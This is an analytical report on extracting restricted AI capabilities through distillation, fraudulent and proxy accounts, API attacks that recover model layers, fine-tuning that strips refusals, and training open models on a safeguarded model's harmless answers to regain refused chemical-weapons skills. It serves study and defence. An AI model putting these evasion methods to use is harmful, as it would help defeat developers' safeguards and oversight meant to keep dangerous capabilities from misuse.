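# How access to model outputs affects attempts to extract restricted AI capabilities

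## Model outputs, restricted capabilities and two opposing predictions

A large language model generates text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. The customer receives the model's output, which is the answer and anything else the developer chooses to return with it, but not the weights, the billions of trained numbers that turn an input into an output.

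Developers also withhold some of what their models can do and some of what they write. A restricted capability, such as giving instructions for making a bomb, is something a model can do but its developer blocks for everyone or allows only for approved users. Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes before its answer and that most developers now withhold or summarise. Extraction means obtaining either without the developer's permission. Whether outsiders extract more or less when developers show more of a model's output is an empirical question, and there are plausible arguments for both answers.

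### What a model can return

A useful model must return at least a final answer, which may be prose, code or a tool call (a request for another program to run a search or execute a command). An answer shows that the model can do the task and gives one example of the task done.

Token probabilities show how the model ranked the possible next tokens. In the notation of *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a model with parameters θ maps the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, to a distribution p_θ(· | x₁, …, xₜ) over the next token. An ordinary reply shows only one token drawn from that distribution at each step, while an interface that returns probabilities also shows part of the distribution, so the customer can tell whether a token was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

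The same paper defines a reasoning trace as a sequence r = (s₁, s₂, …, s_k, a), in which each s is an intermediate step and a is the final answer. A customer who receives all of r, rather than only a, also sees the model's method, including its false starts and checks. A reasoning summary keeps the outline of the method but drops much of the detail.

These differences matter most to someone who wants to train another model. In distillation, a person sends a large set of prompts to one model (the teacher), stores the replies and trains a second model (the student) to produce the same replies. The practice is common and lawful, and becomes contentious when an outsider does it against the teacher's terms of use. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the quantity

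−Σₜ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's reply. The sum is large when the student gives low probabilities to the tokens that the teacher actually wrote. A reply that consists of a single number therefore gives the student a few tokens to learn from. A worked solution can give it several hundred, and they spell out the steps.

The student is usually an existing model that is fine-tuned, meaning it is trained further on a comparatively small set of examples. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on the outputs of three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

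| Training material for the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on traces rather than bare answers raised scores by about 50 percentage points on GSM8K, but by only 1 to 5 on MATH. The value of richer output therefore depends heavily on the task, and probably on whether the student is large enough to use the steps it copies. The GSM8K gain may overstate the improvement in arithmetic. The untuned student scored below 1% on these school-level problems, which suggests that it often failed to set out an answer in the expected form, so some of the gain may come from learning that form. Allouah and colleagues also tested summaries, which carried less information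 than full traces but still produced nontrivial gains, so summarising does not eliminate the problem for developers.

### How providers narrowed their interfaces

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that ordinary customers then had enough access to token probabilities to recover one internal layer of a production model. For two older OpenAI models, this cost under $20. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. The features that leaked information also had legitimate uses, and every available defence reduced functionality to some extent.

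Providers have since been at least as careful with reasoning text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026, customers pay for reasoning tokens and can see how many were used, but cannot read them. They can request a summary, but for the latest models they may have to verify their organisation first. If a customer stores nothing on OpenAI's servers, the API can return the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back on the next turn so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

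Anthropic has reduced customers' access to its models' reasoning in stages. Its 2025 *extended thinking* documentation stated that Claude 4 models returned a summary of their reasoning, with the first few lines in more detail, and gave preventing misuse as one reason. According to more recent documentation, many models return no reasoning text by default. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, among them, though customers can still ask for a summary. For some accounts and models, Anthropic now also returns an error if the customer has altered the earlier part of the conversation to which an encrypted block belongs.

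OpenAI follows the opposite policy with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host the model to return its full reasoning by default, but notes that its own hosted models will not offer this for now. Hiding the reasoning would achieve little, because anyone who runs the weights can read every token the model produces.

### From outputs to weights

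Some customers get fine-tuning access as well as outputs. They upload training examples, the developer trains a private variant of its model on them, and they send requests to that variant. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the customers have changed how the model behaves, so they may find out what it can do when its usual habits, including refusals, have shifted. Someone who has the weights can see all the reasoning and probabilities that a hosted interface can hide, and can modify the model without the developer watching. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, cites an experiment from that year in which researchers removed most of the effect of safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

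In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Brammer replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with a gradient of seven levels. She rates several risks, including malicious use, at each level.

| Level | What outsiders get | Rated risk of malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Low |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Low |
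| 2. Query API | Outputs of a hosted model | Low to medium |
| 3. Modular API | Outputs, plus some components or training information | Medium |
| 4. Gated download | Model files, after registration or application | Medium to high |
| 5. Non-gated download | Model files, with some components withheld | Medium to high |
| 6. Fully open | All components, weights included | High |

Brammer makes clear that the ratings rest partly on a working group's judgement, so they are better read as informed opinion than as measurement. The gradient is also coarse for studying extraction. Level 2 covers both a bare answer and an answer with a reasoning summary, though the table of student scores above suggests that this difference can matter a great deal. Hosted fine-tuning has no level of its own, and level 3 assumes controls that stop users from fine-tuning. A level also describes the access the developer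 intended, which may not last. Meta released LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights were circulating online a week after it began taking requests.

### Structured access and the ways around it

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why developers might keep models behind an interface. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, meant to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane observes that a model is both information (a file that people can inspect, copy and share) and a tool. Releasing only some of the information works badly, because no level of disclosure permits only the beneficial uses. For example, Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, without the last piece of code needed to generate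 replies. The model was unusable unless people found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use. Letting people use the tool without giving them the file avoids this problem, and it lets the developer monitor use, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

The arrangement needs controls on use, modification and reproduction. Controls on use can be part of the software, such as trained refusals and filters, or procedures, such as vetting, quotas and access tiers (permission levels that set which capabilities each user gets). The four routes of extraction correspond fairly closely to these controls.

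Someone with an ordinary account can jailbreak a model by wording requests so that it gives help its developer trained it to refuse. They get this help one answer at a time, and the developer can log the requests and repair the safeguard.

A person can get around access procedures by borrowing, buying or faking an identity, or by using a proxy service, an intermediary that resells access to a model, often to users the developer excludes. The model may then behave exactly as designed, even though the access was meant for someone else.

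In private fine-tuning, a customer defeats the controls on modification by using permitted training access to push the developer's model towards doing something the original refuses to do. This produces a modified model that the customer can keep using, rather than single answers, but the developer still hosts it and can delete it.

Distillation gets around controls on reproducing a model and leaves the outsider with a separate model that the developer cannot monitor, update or withdraw. Shevlane calls this model stealing and suggests query quotas to limit it.

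The routes combine. The campaigns against Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and 2026, for instance, used fraudulent accounts to collect material for distillation.

I think distillation is a deeper problem for the theory of structured access than the other three, because the theory depends on separating the tool from the information needed to rebuild it, and the tool's outputs are information about the tool. A quota makes extracting that information slower and more expensive, but any model worth paying for will produce outputs worth learning from.

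### Why more output might raise extraction, or lower it

Suppose a developer begins to return more than before: fuller reasoning, say, or answers to a class of question that it used to refuse.

One prediction is that richer replies will lead to more extraction. Each reply would provide more training signal, so an extractor would need fewer of them to reach a given level of skill. This would lower the extractor's costs and leave less traffic for the developer to notice. Lower costs would attract more people and make harder capabilities feasible to extract. Detailed replies may also show how a safeguard reacts, which helps anyone probing it.

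Allouah and colleagues state the first step of this argument: the rich outputs that make a system useful and transparent also make its capabilities easier to distill. Their GSM8K results support this step, but their MATH results suggest the effect can be weak. There is less evidence for the later steps. Mathematics is not a restricted capability, and a student model's improvement at word problems after training on worked solutions is little evidence about whether it could learn a skill that the teacher refuses to demonstrate. The experiment also did not test whether more people attempt distillation when it is easier. Brammer's ratings are consistent with the argument, but they compare levels of access rather than richer and poorer output at the same level.

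Several independent arguments support the opposite prediction, that more access to outputs leads to less extraction, and one of them concerns motive. Many people who might bypass a restriction would want something fairly ordinary, such as the reasoning behind an answer or training examples for a small commercial model. If the developer supplies these openly, those people have no reason to use false accounts, and the remaining covert traffic is smaller and easier to monitor. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it doesn't apply to people who want the restricted capability itself, because access to other outputs would not satisfy them.

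Wider access may also help defenders. Brammer lists stress-testing, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and the discovery of vulnerabilities by a larger pool of users among the benefits of openness. The token-probability episode is a small example. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the flaw before publishing, and the companies added defences. The researchers argue for discussing such flaws openly because a flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and another group independently found the same one at about the same time. The example is mixed, though, because the interface that let the researchers find the flaw was itself the flaw, and the remedy was to make it return less information.

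Brammer uses the term "capability overhang" for capabilities that developers did not foresee, and notes that users have found new failure modes in AI systems long after release. Outsiders who see more output have more chances to notice such capabilities and failures, and a developer can safeguard a capability only once it knows the capability exists. But would-be extractors also learn from the discovery that there is something to extract, and Brammer counts capability overhang as a risk that grows with access.

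The definition of extraction can unintentionally settle this dispute. Extraction means obtaining something without permission, so if a developer published all its models' reasoning, extraction of that reasoning would fall to zero even though many more people would have it. That might be a good outcome if the reasoning had been withheld only for commercial reasons. But if the reasoning could teach a student model something dangerous, the fall in extraction would result only from the definition. A better comparison is what people outside the approved group can do before and after access changes.

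### Attempts, success rates and gains

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three quantities: the number of attempts, the share of attempts that succeed, and the capability gained per success. As a first approximation the total is their product,

total gain = attempts × success share × gain per success.

An invented example shows how extraction attempts can rise while successful extraction falls. A developer with a tightly limited interface faces 1,000 attempts in a month, and 20% succeed, which makes 200 successes. After it opens the interface, attempts rise to 3,000, but wider testing has helped the developer repair its safeguards and only 2% succeed. That makes 60 successes, a fall of 70%. If the richer outputs also make each success worth four times as much as before, those 60 are equivalent to 240 of the earlier successes, so total extraction has risen. The two totals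 would be equal if each success were worth about 3.3 times as much as before.

The three quantities also come from different kinds of evidence. Developers can count only the attempts they detect, so a better detector produces a higher count even if nobody's behaviour has changed. Researchers can estimate the share of attempts that succeed by running test requests against a safeguard, but the estimate depends on which requests they choose. Measuring the gain per success requires comparing what the extractor could do before and after, as Allouah and colleagues did with their student model. Their figures measure only this gain, not how many people distill commercial models or how often a provider stops them.

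The "before" in that comparison has to include whatever the extractor could have obtained by other means. Brammer, who calls this counterfactual possession, argues that the people who gain most from a published research paper are those who can apply it but could not have worked it out themselves. The same should hold for model outputs. Even an impressive trick on a hosted model gains an extractor very little if a freely downloadable model could have given equivalent help.

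Successes also do not always add up the way the formula assumes. A jailbroken answer helps whoever received it, but a distilled student model is a file that recipients can pass on and the original holder cannot take back, as Shevlane says of information in general. If somebody posts a student's weights online, that one success may matter more than the other 59 from the 3,000 attempts combined.

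## Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts, 2025 to 2026

Most of the publicly available figures on large-scale distillation come from Anthropic, which published two accounts of it in 2026. In the first, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is roughly one request and Claude's reply.

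MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using other programs. DeepSeek asked for reasoning on a range of tasks and for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can be used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever scores well. A grade gives the model no text to imitate, but it shows which of the model's own attempts was better. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much each company gained.

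Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is a rare direct observation of extractors reacting to a change in what they can access. Anthropic does not report whether MiniMax's total traffic also rose.

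Anthropic sells coding and tool use to customers in any country it supports, so these are not restricted capabilities in the ordinary sense. The three companies broke rules about who may use Claude and for what purpose. However, some of their traffic was aimed at extracting Claude's hidden reasoning.

### Proxy services and resold transcripts

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and gives national security as the reason. The laboratories got around this restriction by using proxy services, also known as "transfer stations". The operators of these services open accounts in bulk, using false identities or stolen payment details, and spread their customers' requests across them. One network that Anthropic found was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated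 customers. When Anthropic closed one account, the operator opened another. Operators earn money on every request, which gives them an incentive to carry as much distillation traffic as possible, as Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

Much of the demand for proxies is unrelated to distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a studio that ran dating apps on Claude through Chinese resellers, and a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but its operator regained access within days.

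Distillers can hide among customers like these, many of whom use a proxy only because Anthropic will not sell to them. That supports the argument for selling to people openly. But opening sales in China would also make access easier for the laboratories, and Anthropic has already had problems where access was easier. According to its February account, people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and offers for start-ups.

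Proxy operators also often save users' prompts and Claude's replies without telling the users, and sell the transcripts to AI companies. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from third-party applications and routing services. According to Anthropic, MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations for training. The choice of models is weak evidence for that, since people in China need a proxy for American models but not for Chinese ones. The concealed ownership is more suggestive, although a company that only wanted to profit from resale would also have reason to hide its involvement.

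Purchased transcripts lack most of the signs of distillation that Anthropic looks for. The February account lists massive volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus as the hallmarks, and a real user's conversation need not have any of them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also suggests that direct collection may be simple enough to stop, while purchased conversations remain hard to catch. But the buyer does not control the questions. A laboratory that wants ten thousand solved problems in one branch of mathematics cannot count on finding them in other people's chats, but it can expect to find plenty of real coding work.

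Three companies also sent their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot secretly forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training, Anthropic reports. Over one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek did much the same to selected customers who were using its models through other companies' coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model, then replayed their sessions to Claude and kept the results. The requests contained customers' private data, including, in one DeepSeek case, live credentials for a Russian government database.

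### The September totals

Anthropic reported in September that it had found distillation by seven Chinese companies since its first disclosure, and it gave totals for five of them. Each daily average below is a company's total divided by the number of days in the period it covers. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are based on the assumption that this period includes all 92 days from the start of May to the end of July.

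| Company | Window in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

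Alibaba's campaign is the largest that Anthropic has measured. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. The average account in the February disclosure had produced only about 670 exchanges in total. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant, to build training environments and to study model architecture, and it is unclear how many of the 151 million exchanges came from that work.

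Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in one ten-day period in June. This total includes processing as well as collection, since in most of the exchanges Claude was cleaning up text that Zhipu had already distilled. Zhipu also tried to collect cyber skills from American models. There are no totals for SenseTime and MiniMax, the companies that Anthropic links to resold transcripts and a covert proxy.

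### Attribution and enforcement

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by correlating IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had identical usage patterns and coordinated timing, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the laboratory. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product roadmap.

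Such matches are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders cannot check them without Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the same February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The totals for each company may be inexact, because some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Bans alone achieved little. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to find the organisation behind a proxy network before it acts, so that it can close all of the organisation's routes at once. It has trained classifiers to detect distillation requests, and it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. Owners of accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an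 unsupported country may have to verify their identity. Anthropic also has Claude summarise its reasoning, so that a stolen transcript contains less. Anthropic does not estimate how much these measures together have reduced distillation.

### The joint advisory and its dates

The US government took up the accusations in April 2026, when a White House memo alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities mainly based in China, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

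On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI gave a more detailed account in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly warns against overstating this last claim, because awareness is weaker than direction and the agencies call even awareness only likely.

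The agencies advise developers to check identities more strictly and to watch for accounts that run day and night with no human usage pattern, or that reach maximum usage as soon as they open, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They also suggest altering responses to suspected distillers without telling them.

The entry on DeepSeek contains a chronological error. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3, a general model, and R1, the reasoning model built on it. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, all after the period the agencies give. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, also came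 too late for R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps an entry called "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time to train either model.

The most likely explanation is loose drafting. DeepSeek reused both names for updated versions during 2025, and the agencies may have merged several campaigns under one heading with the wrong end date. If so, DeepSeek may well have distilled all twelve models for some purpose. But most of the models on the list cannot explain the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous and led people to ask how a Chinese company had caught up for so little money.

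Other entries raise smaller doubts. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but M2 first came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to get its outputs.

The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of this on 22 July, according to *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026). Anthropic had published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, so Moonshot would have had at most about six weeks to collect the data and train on it. That is little time, but MiniMax moved to a new model within a day, which shows how quickly collection can start, and fine-tuning late in a model's development takes far less time than training it from the beginning. Anthropic's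 September account gives the claim little support. It describes campaigns against Opus models, mentions one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models, and names only Zhipu as having tried to target Fable.

The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. This is a fair criticism of how people used the figure, but DeepSeek had presented it in its V3 technical report as the cost of only the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments.

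Where the advisory agrees with Anthropic, it supports the company's claims less strongly than it appears to. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may be relying partly on the company's evidence.

### Why the counts rose

The September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The increase could reflect more distillation, better detection or longer counting periods. The February post gives no dates for its totals, so outsiders cannot calculate rates from them, but they can set some limits on what the rates could be.

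Differences in the periods covered cannot be the main explanation for DeepSeek's increase, because at July's average rate the 150,000 exchanges in the first report would have taken about four hours. They could explain Moonshot's increase if its first campaign lasted two weeks, since its earlier 3.4 million exchanges equal two weeks of traffic at the later rate. However, the agencies date Moonshot's activity back to mid-2025, and if the first figure covers six months, the company's rate rose about thirteenfold.

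Better detection probably explains part of the increase. Alibaba makes up four fifths of the September total but does not appear in the February account. Yet the NSA, CISA and FBI write that Alibaba was distilling Claude models in late 2025, and that StepFun was doing so by early 2026. If they are right, Anthropic had either missed this traffic or could not yet identify its source. It has since strengthened its classifiers and begun tracing proxy networks to organisations, and both changes would raise the totals.

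The totals also cover different activities. Some of the later exchanges relayed customer requests or cleaned old data, and a single agentic coding task can take dozens of exchanges. No company's total includes purchased transcripts. MiniMax had a total of 13 million exchanges in February but no figure in September, when Anthropic was accusing it of running a covert proxy.

Distillation of Claude very likely grew, because Anthropic is unlikely to have overlooked 3 million exchanges a day from one company while writing its February report. The size of the growth is unknown, and twelvefold is not a sensible estimate.

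Attempts increased even though Anthropic was showing customers less of Claude's reasoning over this period, which counts against the simple idea that withholding output reduces the number of attempts. But Anthropic was also releasing more capable models to the public, which made Claude more attractive to copy, and the two effects cannot be separated here. A comparison between models supports restricting access, because Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. However, Anthropic may have missed some attempts, and the laboratories had a strong alternative in the Opus models, so the lack of observed attempts does not show that they were unable to gain access to the Mythos models.

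### The Chinese replies and the countercharge

The Chinese government rejected each round of accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance in July and again in September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). After the advisory, The Next Web reported that none of the six companies had answered requests for comment.

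The fullest reply came from the Ministry of Commerce on 9 September, and National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* includes a translation. The ministry calls the accusation baseless and without legal basis, and defends distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, but it never says that the six companies did not train on Claude or GPT outputs. It also objects to the broad geographical restrictions in some American developers' user agreements, which it considers unfair. That objection is closer to an argument that the access should have been legitimate than to a denial that it took place. Xinhua's separate English report, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), says the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a pretext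 for acting against Chinese companies.

The ministry counters that American firms distil Chinese models extensively and that Washington applies a double standard. American firms do some of this. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, and Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit equivalent use of their outputs.

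The charge of a double standard is stronger when it concerns distillation between American companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. But the joint advisory concerns only companies based in China. Besides distillation, Anthropic alleges the use of fake identities and stolen payment details, and the diversion of customers' private data. The ministry's defence of distillation as a technique does not answer those allegations.

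### How much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains

Several independent writers doubt that cutting off access would slow these companies badly, as it should if the agencies are right that distillation is the core of their strategy. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the effect of distillation is oversold. He grants that training on relatively few frontier outputs gives a student model an excellent start in reasoning before its developer trains it further. But he does not regard these outputs as the main driver of Chinese progress and does not expect losing them to hamper the laboratories greatly.

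A developer typically trains a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on worked examples so that it sets out its reasoning usefully, then uses reinforcement learning to improve on what it can already do. Distilled data can help most directly at the fine-tuning stage. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, far more than the billions of tokens in the advisory. But it also reported using about 800,000 examples in a fine-tuning stage for R1, and even a campaign of 150,000 exchanges is substantial compared with that. A small amount of distilled data could therefore matter a good deal, though its value depends on what the developer can do in the other stages.

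In his newsletter Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic's February post with *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He describes today's distillation as a kind of synthetic data, since the student usually learns from the teacher's text rather than from its probabilities, as in the original 2015 technique. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers. A developer can therefore distil without using Claude or GPT, which weakens the claim that strong open models must be disguised copies of them. It does not refute the claim entirely, because an open teacher may itself have learned from Claude.

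Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plentiful data of their own. Anthropic's totals fit awkwardly with the second prediction. Alibaba, one of those large companies, ran by far the largest campaign, and Xiaomi, which the article describes as rich in data, ran another. They may have distilled because it was cheap and convenient, without depending on it, but they evidently thought it worth using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

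The case for a larger effect rests partly on papers by Chinese researchers. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* draws on academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds a deliberate effort to distil step-by-step reasoning, the capability that costs most to build. Researchers linked to the military and the defence industry did much of the work on avoiding detection. The papers are good evidence of intent and interest, but they cannot establish how much of a commercial model's performance came from distillation.

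Spending patterns offer an indirect test for copying. A company that copies methods or answers from the frontier should need fewer experiments of its own, so its final training runs should take up a larger share of its research computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, compared these shares after MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when preparing to sell stock. Final training runs took less than half of the budget at both companies. MiniMax's share was relatively high, as the copying hypothesis predicts, but Z.ai's was not. With mixed results from only three companies, Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive. Both MiniMax and Z.ai appear in Anthropic's reports and in the advisory, so the difference between them is not explained by only one being under suspicion.

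The gap in performance is even less conclusive. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Copying would produce a lag like this, because developers cannot copy a model before its release, but so would slower independent work with fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* sees no reason to expect laboratories with little computing power to find new software innovations much faster than those with a lot, and treats replicating other people's innovations as a separate way to keep up. Laboratories can replicate innovations from published papers and open models as well as from a competitor's outputs.

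This evidence suggests that distillation probably saves Chinese developers time and money in the later stages of training, but nothing in the public record establishes that it is the core of their strategy, as the agencies describe it. Anthropic is more confident of the benefit, and states that in its own research distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also reports that a distilled model can help people reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber security even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It gives no experimental set-up or scores for these findings. The second would matter more for restricted capabilities than any of the totals, because it would mean that a developer can refuse every dangerous request and still pass on part of the skill through its ordinary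 answers.

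## Training on harmless answers and the recovery of a refused skill

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea behind that second finding, though in chemistry rather than biology or cyber security. The researchers trained open-weight models on a safeguarded commercial model's answers to requests it did not refuse, then measured how much the trained models improved at tasks the commercial model refuses. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, so this is not an outside check on the company, but the paper gives scores and comparisons that other researchers can examine.

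An open-weight model will attempt any task once somebody has removed its refusals, but it often lacks the knowledge to do hard science well. A leading commercial model has more of that knowledge but refuses to provide the dangerous part. The concern is that training the open-weight model on the commercial model's harmless answers could transfer enough knowledge for it to perform the tasks the commercial model refuses.

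The main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which answered harmless questions from a field related to chemical weapons. The researchers screened hazardous material out of the training set so that any improvement could come only from the harmless answers. They fine-tuned four open-weight models that no longer refused requests and tested them on eight chemical weapons tasks, the same ones Anthropic had used to test its own safeguards.

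### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues report their results as performance gap recovered (PGR), defined as

PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W)).

Here m is a score for the quality of an answer, W is the weak model before this training, F is the same model afterwards, and S is the strong model without its restrictions. PGR is 0% if training didn't change the weak model's score and 100% if F matched S. For example, if W scores 2.0, F scores 2.8 and S scores 4.0, training closed 0.8 points of the original 2.0-point gap, so PGR is 40%. PGR is negative if training lowered the score and above 100% if F outscored S.

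The researchers calculate PGR for each task and then average the results. When the weak and strong models have similar scores, a small gain by the student can produce a large PGR. If the weak model scored 3.0 and the strong model scored 3.2, a student that reached 3.4 would have a PGR of 200% after gaining only 0.4 points. The researchers therefore drop any task on which the strong model's lead is less than four times its standard error (a measure of how much the lead could vary by chance).

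PGR measures how much of the gap to the strong model a student closes, not the absolute quality of its answers. A PGR of 40% does not mean that 40% of the student's answers would work in a laboratory. If the strong model's own answers contain mistakes that would ruin the procedure, a student could close much of the gap without producing one usable procedure.

### What the students recovered

Llama 3.3 70B gained the most, recovering 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest student, recovered 24.7%.

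To test whether the teacher mattered, the researchers also trained the weak student models on their own answers and, separately, on open-source chemistry textbooks. Both produced comparatively small gains or made the students worse. The textbooks contained more text than the teacher's answers, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference.

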